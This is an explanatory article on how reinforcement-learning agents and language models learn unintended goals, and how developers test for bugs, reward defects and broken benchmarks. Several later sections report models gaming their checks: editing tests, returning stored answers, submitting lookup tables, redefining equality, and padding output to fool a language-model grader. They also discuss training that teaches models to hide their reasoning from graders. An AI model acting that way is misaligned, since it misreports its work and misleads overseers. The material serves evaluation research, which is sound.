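# Testing reinforcement learning agents for hidden training-induced biases and misgeneralisation

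## How an agent trained by reward can learn the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent attempts a task, code gives the result a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more frequent. Much of the research uses video games and simulated mazes, but the method is now also a standard stage in training large language models, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer note in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

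Reinforcement learning shapes an agent only through reward, so an agent can score well and still have learnt something its developers never intended. Testing for such faults means finding a situation, a measurement or a way of inspecting the network's internals that reveals the unintended lesson.

### One small game

We can introduce the vocabulary with CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted for their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the left of a level and tries to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the attempt.

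The *environment* is the game, including its rules and scoring. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The *reward* is the points the agent receives at each moment, and the *return* is the total reward over one episode, which in this game is either 10 or 0. The agent's *policy* is the rule it has learnt for choosing an action (left, right or jump) from what it observes on the screen. Here the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network.

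A generator produces new levels during training. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets in these levels and how often each occurs. Langosco and colleagues set their generator to always place the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Training also depends on chance, because the network starts with random weights and the generator makes random levels. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing it produces a different agent from the same training procedure.

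### What the training objective leaves open

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. When training draws on many levels, the quantity to maximise becomes an average over them:

J(π) = Σ p(θ) · V(π, θ)

Here π is a policy, θ is a level, p(θ) is how often that level appears in training, V(π, θ) is the policy's expected return in that level, and the sum runs over all levels. A level that never appears in training has p(θ) = 0, so what a policy would do there does not affect J.

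If the coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level, "go to the coin" and "run right until the wall" lead to the same place. Both policies earn 10 points whenever they survive the obstacles, so the objective doesn't favour either. "Run right" is a *proxy*, a goal that produces the same behaviour as the intended one in training but can produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Including a few training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy may not remove the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for returns on a scale from 0 to 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best possible true return there by more than C. If a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and the proxy is harmless in the rest, a policy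 that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, this policy counts as a success. If a larger fraction β of levels are distinguishing after release, its average loss there can exceed β times C. With α at 1 per cent, β at 90 per cent and C at 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 in use.

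The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) says that which of two equally scoring policies an agent learns depends on the system's inductive bias (the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the initial weights.

The random seed can have a large effect on what an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. In one experiment they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Most still navigated competently, but many went for the line and others for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek favour an explanation based on colour channels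 over one in which some agents value shape and others colour. A screen makes yellow from red and green, so an agent can detect the yellow line through either channel, and the seed influences which one it comes to rely on. A follow-up test on black backgrounds only partly supports this explanation. An agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choices between the gem and a red line. Some preferences were rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

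*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already reported the same pattern for machine-learning predictors generally. Choices as arbitrary as the random seed did not change the ordinary test score but did change behaviour under stress tests. A finding about one trained agent may therefore not hold for another that differs only in such choices.

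Agents can have coherent preferences outside the training distribution, even when no term in the objective specified them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes that each held a single goal object, so the agents never had to choose between two objects during training. They then tested every agent on 276 pairings of objects and gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often.

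### Four ways to run past a coin

Suppose developers watch a trained agent run past a coin it should have collected. At least four different histories could have led to this behaviour, and in each case the *training curve*, the plot of average return over training, would have looked healthy.

The program may contain an *implementation error*, meaning code or configuration that doesn't do what its authors intended. Suppose someone swapped two object codes, so the game gives 10 points for touching the end wall and nothing for the coin. The agent learns to reach the wall, and its reward curve climbs towards 10 because the plotting code uses the same faulty reward.

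The code can also run exactly as written but reward behaviour its designers did not want, which is a *reward defect*. For example, to speed up learning, they might add one point for every new column of the level that the figure reaches, forgetting that the coin ends the episode. An agent with more than ten columns still ahead of it then gets more reward by leaving the coin alone. The reward curve looks good because skipping coins raises it. Collecting reward in this way, or through a broken grader (the program or model that turns an agent's output into a score), is *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, in which a boat-racing agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, never finished the course, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

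The third history needs no fault in the reward. Early in training, the runs with well-timed jumps may also happen to be runs in which the figure never turns back. Only the jumps help win the coin, but the training algorithm makes everything about those runs more likely, including never turning back. The finished agent seeks coins but carries on when it overshoots one. If it seldom overshoots in the training levels, the habit barely reduces its reward and hardly shows in the curve. This is a *selection effect*, in which a trait spreads because it occurs more often in highly rewarded episodes, even though the trait itself was not rewarded. Soubki and colleagues, who study it in language models under the name "trait hitchhiking", distinguish it from reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

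Finally, the code and reward may both be right but the training levels too uniform. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always stood at the right-hand end. The agents learnt to run right, and they generally ignored the coin when it was moved. Such a difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use is called a *distribution shift*. The training curve could not have revealed the problem, because running right and reaching the coin earned the same return on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give more frequent signs of progress.

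Footage of the agent missing the coin would look much the same in all four cases, but other evidence would differ. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward while it misbehaves, whereas an agent that pursues a proxy in new situations scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Unlike the learnt proxy, the habit of never turning back was visible throughout training, and counting leftward moves would have revealed it.

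### The wrong goal and lost competence

An agent can fail in two ways after a distribution shift. In a *capability failure*, it no longer acts competently and may get stuck, fall into pits, or move at random. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the rewards it received in training were correct.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures, incompetent and competent, in a single agent. It had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a simulated landscape. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. This was much worse than the incompetent failure,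 since standing still or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

A drop in score cannot show whether an agent has failed to act competently or has competently pursued the wrong goal. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the gap between training and testing performance as a measure of generalisation, but an agent that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both score 0. Langosco and colleagues therefore propose a formal criterion for the second kind of failure. The agent's return in the new environment must be low, and its path must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a rule with no goal. They compute these two probabilities by averaging over many candidate rewards and many goalless policies, respectively. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was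 goal-directed when it walked reliably to the goal's old position. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when its starting point changed. The criterion works there because the list of possible goals is short, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Under their provisional test, an agent is capable if tuning it to do the task well takes much less training than teaching it the task from scratch. An agent that runs past coins because it can no longer recognise them on a new background might fail this test, even if its running looks purposeful.

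The distinction also affects which repairs work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learnt models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what earns reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce capability failures. But if the model of reward is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

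### Hidden faults and mixed causes

A fault is *hidden* here if it does not show in the score that developers watch, whether or not the agent conceals it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in its language models, which began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation collapsed and no training metric spiked. Staff checked the model's verbal tics after complaints that it was overfamiliar, and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

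The model's habit of mentioning creatures had more than one cause. One was a defective reward, which was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality but also favoured answers with creatures in them, without its designers knowing. But the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the personality training, and describes how reusing model-written answers as training data can reinforce such a habit.

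An implementation error can leave a lasting bias in a similar way. Suppose the developers of the coin game discover the swapped object codes halfway through training and correct them, in levels where the coin stands beside the end wall. The reward is now right, but running to the wall still earns it, so no later episode gives the agent a reason to change the behaviour it learnt from the bug. Brown and Young found that agents first trained to seek one object, and then trained to seek a different one, continued to favour features of the first. Their mazes are a toy setting, but the result is a reason to examine an agent's whole training history and not only the final version of its reward.

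*Behavioural evaluation* means judging an agent by its outputs and actions, without looking inside the network. In the coin game, a tester moves the coin, runs many episodes and records what the agent reaches in each one.

A *mechanistic explanation* describes which internal features and computations produce a behaviour, and researchers check it by intervening on them. For the same agent, a researcher might look for the part of the network that responds to the end wall, switch it off, and see whether the agent still runs past the coin.

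## Errors in the training code, the environment and the grader

A bug often makes an ordinary program crash or print something absurd, but a reinforcement learning program with a bug usually keeps training, because the algorithm fits the agent to the system around it, including any faults. This happened in the coin game with the swapped object codes.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, from silent bugs, which have no immediate or obvious symptom. Catching a silent bug requires a *test oracle*, a rule that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. No single oracle works for all silent bugs, because the correct output depends on the function, its input and the context. Trained agents add a further difficulty. He, Shi and colleagues point out in *Learning from the Test* (2026) that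 the highest possible return in a complex environment is usually unknown, so a mediocre return may mean faulty code or just a hard task.

A bug in the training code can have few visible symptoms. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a question from the programming forum Stack Overflow, in which a developer was training an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise called CartPole. The program ran, but the reward settled at a mediocre level. The developer had forgotten exploration, so the agent always took the action that its network currently rated highest. The accepted answer added a rule that picks a random action with probability 2^(−episode/30), which is 1 at episode 0, one half at episode 30 and one eighth at episode 90.

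### What developers get wrong

Nikanjam and colleagues examined 761 forum questions and bug reports. Excluding ordinary programming mistakes and faults that can occur in any neural network left 27 cases of 11 types. These types concern how the program steps through the environment, how the agent explores, how the code updates the networks, and what the output layer produces. In a survey of 19 developers and researchers, at least 37 per cent had encountered each type. Missing exploration had affected 89 per cent, and 63 per cent rated it both serious and hard to fix.

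*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,787 posts and concentrated on people who use an established library instead of writing the algorithm themselves. Its taxonomy has 48 fault types in eight groups. Many are poorly chosen settings, such as a badly sized store of past experience or too little training, where the code works as written. It also leaves out generic coding errors, so neither taxonomy shows how often programmers make mistakes such as typing a plus instead of a minus.

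### Signs, scales and endings

A wrong sign in the reward code can produce an excellent training curve. Suppose the coin game's code should subtract 0.02 points at every step to make the agent hurry, but adds them instead. If the coin is worth 10 points and an episode can last 1,000 steps, an agent that waits beside the coin until the last moment collects almost 30 points, while one that takes the coin promptly gets little more than 10. The only clue in the curve is that it rises above 10, which would be impossible in the intended game.

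Scaling errors are harder to spot. Developers often multiply rewards by a constant or clip them to a fixed range, and Thomas and colleagues list both missing and unnecessary scaling among real faults. If a game pays 10 points for a coin and 1 for a gem, clipping every reward at 1 makes the two equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin. Nikanjam and colleagues describe a related fault in the output layer. A sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a network that ends in one can't predict a reward of 10.

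Both taxonomies include faults in how the code handles the end of an episode. Many algorithms estimate the value V of a situation, meaning the reward the agent can still expect from there, by moving it towards a target:

target = r + γ · V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. When an episode ends, there is no next situation, so the second term must be zero, and the code checks a flag for this. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the figure falls into a pit, but the code misses the flag and treats the start of the next level as s′. If the agent values that start at 8, the target for the fatal jump is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 instead of 0. In a hard level that the agent values at only 5, jumping into the pit now looks better than playing on. The average return can still rise, because the agent keeps collecting coins in the easy levels.

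### What the agent can see and how the grader marks it

An *observation leak* gives the agent information that it won't have, or shouldn't use, in the real task. Neither taxonomy has a category for it, although Thomas and colleagues list the opposite fault, in which the agent's observations leave out something it needs. Leaks matter for language-model agents that learn to program, because their environment is often a copy of a software project from just before someone fixed a bug, and the grader runs tests that the fixed version passes. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the environment-building business. One researcher told them that a carelessly prepared copy lets a model check out future commits, which are later saved versions of the project, including one with the fix. A model that finds the fix gets full marks and learns to look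 for the answer.

A faulty grader may accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and rejecting right ones can stall training without any error message. Some common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores zero. Those zeros don't show whether the task is impossible or just very hard. To check, the people Barber and Denain interviewed have another person solve the task blind, or require at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A single success proves only that the grader can give a passing score, since the model may have used a shortcut. Graders that run as written but still allow shortcuts are reward defects, which have their own section.

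### Two programs running one model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses one program, an inference engine, to generate answers quickly and another to compute how to change the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but they can assign different probabilities to the same token (a word or fragment of a word). *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. The basic training formula assumes that the answers came from the model it is updating, but because of the mismatch they came from a slightly different one.

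*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter. It compares the widely used engine vLLM with a new engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, while keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, a model of 30 billion parameters improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on held-out competition mathematics from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a mathematics score of 0.534.

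The usual monitors can miss the start of such a collapse. Many developers track the KL divergence, which measures how far an update has moved the model's probabilities. In one run with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run. It was more informative to check directly whether token probabilities moved in the right direction. An update should make the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse-than-average answers less probable. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3 per cent of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact.

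The mismatch can lower performance without causing collapse, so an affected run can look successful on its own. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), a model trained to solve school mathematics problems reached a success rate of 0.60 with the ordinary pair of programs and 0.73 when the researchers made the two programs bit-identical.

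*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists five sources of mismatch in the software and a separate repair for each.

| Source | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | The engine keeps an earlier copy of the model while training moves on | Copy the new weights over more often |
| Numerics | Low precision or different low-level code shifts the probabilities | Use higher precision, or code whose results do not depend on batch size |
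| Sampling and reporting | The engine draws from a shortened list of likely tokens but reports probabilities for the full list | Report the probabilities it actually drew from |
| Retokenisation | The engine sends plain text, and the training program splits it into different tokens | Send the token numbers |
| Response selection | A filter drops answers because of their reward, or long answers arrive late | Form batches without regard to the outcome |

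The right repair depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a small model for 40 steps on an arithmetic game, and it reached 46.5 per cent accuracy without a mismatch. Accuracy fell to 26.4 per cent with a low-precision engine and to 0.2 per cent with an engine that used old weights. A correction called score centering restored accuracy to 46.5 per cent in the low-precision case, but raised it to only 12.2 per cent in the old-weights case. A developer who responds to a falling reward with a standard fix may therefore be correcting the wrong fault.

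### Checking the parts

The simplest check is to run a task whose correct score is already known. In a coin level with no obstacles, a scripted player that walks to the coin must score 10, and one that stands still must score 0. In a programming task, the reference solution must pass the grader and an empty submission must fail. If any of these results is wrong, the error is in the environment or the grader, because no training has happened yet.

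Developers can also test single components, for example by feeding the same text to the inference engine and the training program and comparing the probabilities, or by ending an episode in every possible way and checking the flag each time. Nikanjam and colleagues automated part of this work with DRLinter, a tool that searches a program's source code for known fault patterns without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of which had faults the researchers had planted, it found 75 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms. The sample is small, and the tool covers a single algorithm and looks only for faults from its makers' own taxonomy.

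Detecting faults that only reduce performance calls for repeated training runs. Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), drew attention to how strongly results depend on the seed. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020), did the same for small details of the code. Suppose returns are roughly normally distributed across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of three runs then has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±5 points, which ten runs narrow to about ±1.4. Three runs would therefore be too few to reliably detect a bug that lowers returns by 2 points.

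Variation between seeds can also serve as a baseline for judging how much an error changed the model. Li and colleagues measured how far apart two fault-free training runs end up by chance, and expressed the effect of each mismatch as a multiple of that distance. Without a correction, the low-precision engine left the model about 13 times that distance from a fault-free run, and the engine with old weights left it 345 times that distance away.

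### Planting faults on purpose

A clean result from a test suite is weak evidence if the suite cannot detect faults. *Mutation testing* measures this ability by planting known faults in a program and counting how many the suite detects. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of planted fault from their taxonomy and built eight of them into a tool, μPRL. Examples are a changed discount factor, shortened training and a changed delay before learning begins.

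For each setting they trained ten pairs of agents, one normal and one faulty, with the same seed for both. They ran both agents through the test scenarios and used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to decide whether the faulty agent failed significantly more often. They left out pairs in which the faulty agent did better. They also discarded faults that made no measurable difference even in the training scenarios, and faults so crude that the agent failed in more than 90 per cent of the training scenarios its partner could handle. The suite's *mutation score* is the average share of the remaining pairs in which it detects the fault.

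The researchers checked whether this score separates good test suites from poor ones. Their weak suite was the 50 of 200 random starting positions in which the normal agent was most comfortably in control. Their strong suite was 100 difficult starting positions chosen by a network trained to predict failures. In a moon-landing game, the weak suite scored 0.08 and the strong one 0.73 with one training algorithm. In a parking task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.95. In CartPole, they were 0.66 and 0.71, because the task was too easy to separate the suites well.

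Thomas and colleagues emphasise a relative measure, the gap between the two suites' scores divided by the strong suite's score. With their tool, it was between 0.50 and 1.00 in every environment except CartPole. With an earlier tool, RLMutation, it never exceeded 0.04 in the two environments where they could compare the tools. But the strong suite's absolute score in Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints, was only 0.17 with one algorithm and 0.10 with another, so the suite missed most of the planted faults that had a measurable effect in training.

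None of the eight faults in μPRL involves episode endings or observations. The method also counts only successes and failures, so it would miss a planted fault that changed how an agent reaches its goal but not how often. Many hidden biases have this effect.

### A month without changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed all environments before and during training runs, and a human had to rule on each environment it flagged. By spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them.

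In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that rewards and environments must meet, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in the production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the figure covers more than implementation errors.

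In some cases the automated monitors correctly flagged an environment but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the flawed environment stayed in training for longer. Anthropic also says it has found that defective environments, which a model can cheat in or cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Impossible tasks also cause problems in testing, because an agent that cannot complete a challenge will often look for another way and may go beyond what the test allows. Anthropic therefore asks outside organisations that test its models to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable in principle.

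Another reason for the freeze was a fault that would not have shown up in any score. Anthropic's models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and the company tries to keep this text from affecting the reward. If a grader sees the reasoning, training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and to hide what drives its choices. Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought because of several misconfigurations.

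*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that the error affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview, and that it also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. It is unclear how much harm these errors did. Ryan, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but doesn't consider these accidents the main cause.

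### How large an audit has to be

Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random samples of the exact input to the grader would probably have caught the 8 per cent error. A task description or a summary in a log shows what the grader should receive. To check whether the input contains the chain of thought, a developer needs a record of the final input after every script has run.

If a fraction p of the samples is faulty and the auditor draws n of them independently at random, the probability of missing every faulty one is

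P(miss) = (1 − p)^n

With p at 8 per cent and n at 100, the chance of missing every faulty sample is 0.92^100, or about 0.02 per cent, so Redwood's arithmetic holds with a wide margin. Thirty-six samples would already give a 95 per cent chance of catching the error. But the required sample grows quickly as faults become rarer. If 0.1 per cent of samples are faulty, an audit of 100 finds none of them about 90 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of detection then takes about 3,000 samples, or about 30,000 if the fault rate is 0.01 per cent. Redwood concedes that an audit would have been less likely to catch the smaller Opus 4.6 error.

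The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault on sight. If the auditor notices each faulty sample only with probability d, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − p·d)^n. For the 8 per cent error and 100 samples, that chance is still below 2 per cent when d is one half, but rises to about 45 per cent when d is one tenth. The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct flags show that d can fall well below 1. Redwood makes its claim conditional on the reader knowing that the chain of thought must not appear. It adds that an audit is harder before the first production run, when nobody yet has a representative sample of the environments.

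Rare faults need an automatic test, and Redwood proposes one. A program takes a recorded episode, changes only the chain of thought and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. Nobody has to read the samples, so developers could run the test on every environment instead of a selection.

### When the test is broken

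The tests developers use to judge a finished agent can contain the same faults as its training environments. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code but not the tests that grade its repair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500.

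OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six software engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI judged 59.4 per cent of these problems materially flawed. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it used any other name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those the task described. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults.

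The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or at least 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. A model that failed only those 82 would score about 84 per cent, not far above the best published result of 80.9 per cent.

Some models passed flawed problems, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not specify, and the model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This is an observation leak through the training data, and it means that faulty tests reward models for having seen the answer.

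OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of all 731 tasks), and a separate panel of engineers found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so accept incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1 per cent. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

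OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Pass rates had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, either because the tests were too lax or because the model somehow supplied requirements that the tasks left out.

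## Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Testers can find a bug by comparing the code with its specification, but they can't find a reward defect this way, because the code correctly implements a mistaken specification. They have to compare the reward with what the designers wanted, which often nobody has written down in full.

CoastRunners, the game in the 2016 boat-race example, gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But three targets in a lagoon kept reappearing, and the agent timed its circles to hit each one as it reappeared.

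Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a *shaping reward*, a bonus along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and warns that such bonuses can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based bonus assigns every situation a value Φ and pays for the change in it:

bonus = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 1, a boat that gains 5 points by approaching the finish loses the same 5 points when it turns back, so a full circle gains it nothing. The targets in the lagoon, by contrast, gave the boat points again on every lap.

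Careful design can't rule out such mismatches in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a pair of rewards, such as the training reward and the one the designers intended, as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on the first and lowers it on the second. If the agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction in which return rises. Unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Training may never make that change, and unhackable pairs do exist for limited sets of policies. Whether a reward is safe therefore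 depends on which policies training can reach, and developers have to find that out by testing.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A coding agent usually earns its reward when its patch, a set of changes to a program, passes tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests show whether a patch passes, not how the agent produced it. The agent may have retrieved the original fix, edited the tests, or fitted its code to the tests it could see. In the training data of one open coding agent, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a patch that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers.

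Reward defects are not always easy to distinguish from implementation errors. It is a bug if a developer forgets to run half of the tests, but a reward defect if all the tests run and cover too little. An agent can exploit either, and most of the agent tests below detect both.

### Rewarding an agent that does nothing

Empty submissions can reveal reward defects as well as broken graders. If an agent can pass a task by doing nothing, training on that task would reward inaction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a check on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. A recorded successful run scored 1, and the same run with one wrong database entry scored 0, so the scorer caught the error. But an agent that did nothing would pass 5 of 115 retail tasks, because their correct outcome was to change nothing and report nothing. *Establishing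 Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar case, in which an agent that returned nothing passed a task without looking anything up or interpreting the ticket rules.

A policy can earn reward without solving the task by always giving the most common answer. In one task from *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent has to write a program that computes the layout of web pages. Most elements of a page share the setting "display: block", so a program that always printed this would often get that setting right. The grader therefore credits an element only if all of its layout values are correct.

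Hand-written bad policies cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought of. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained with a grader that relied partly on a language model's judgement. The agent learnt to fill its messages with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the language model to approve wrong answers. An extra style check stopped this, but few people would have listed meaningless code as a bad policy before seeing it work.

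### Comparing the reward with a stricter measure

Developers can also keep a second, stricter measure out of training and watch whether it rises along with the reward. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 large programming tasks on this principle. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which check features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests try joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the gap

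Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. For the coding agent Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden test scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs as its compiler.

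Zhao and colleagues also plotted the gap over successive rounds of revision. The gap persisted over more rounds, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe. Their models did not learn between rounds, but testers can make the same plot for a training run, with one point for each checkpoint. If the reward keeps rising while the stricter score stalls or falls, the reward may be reinforcing the wrong behaviour.

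A gap alone doesn't prove reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues interpret every positive gap as a sign of it, but they also find larger gaps in weaker models. A weak model that honestly tried to build a database but couldn't make its features work together would also produce a gap. The lookup table is clearly a hack only because someone can read the code. The measure can also miss a hack, because a shortcut that passes both sets of tests produces no gap.

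### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The researchers made them by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. Some tasks contain a single wrong expected value. Others keep the original test and add a second one that requires a different result for the same input. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed. They discarded 8.8 per cent of the single-value changes and 3.4 per cent of the contradictory pairs because either the fix or the empty patch passed.

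Each model had instructions to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that counted how often the tests had called a function and returned a different answer each time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

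These rates depend heavily on the prompt. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under a loose prompt and in 1 per cent under a prompt telling it to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed. Its score on the original puzzles did not differ significantly between prompts. When the researchers let models end a SWE-bench task by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

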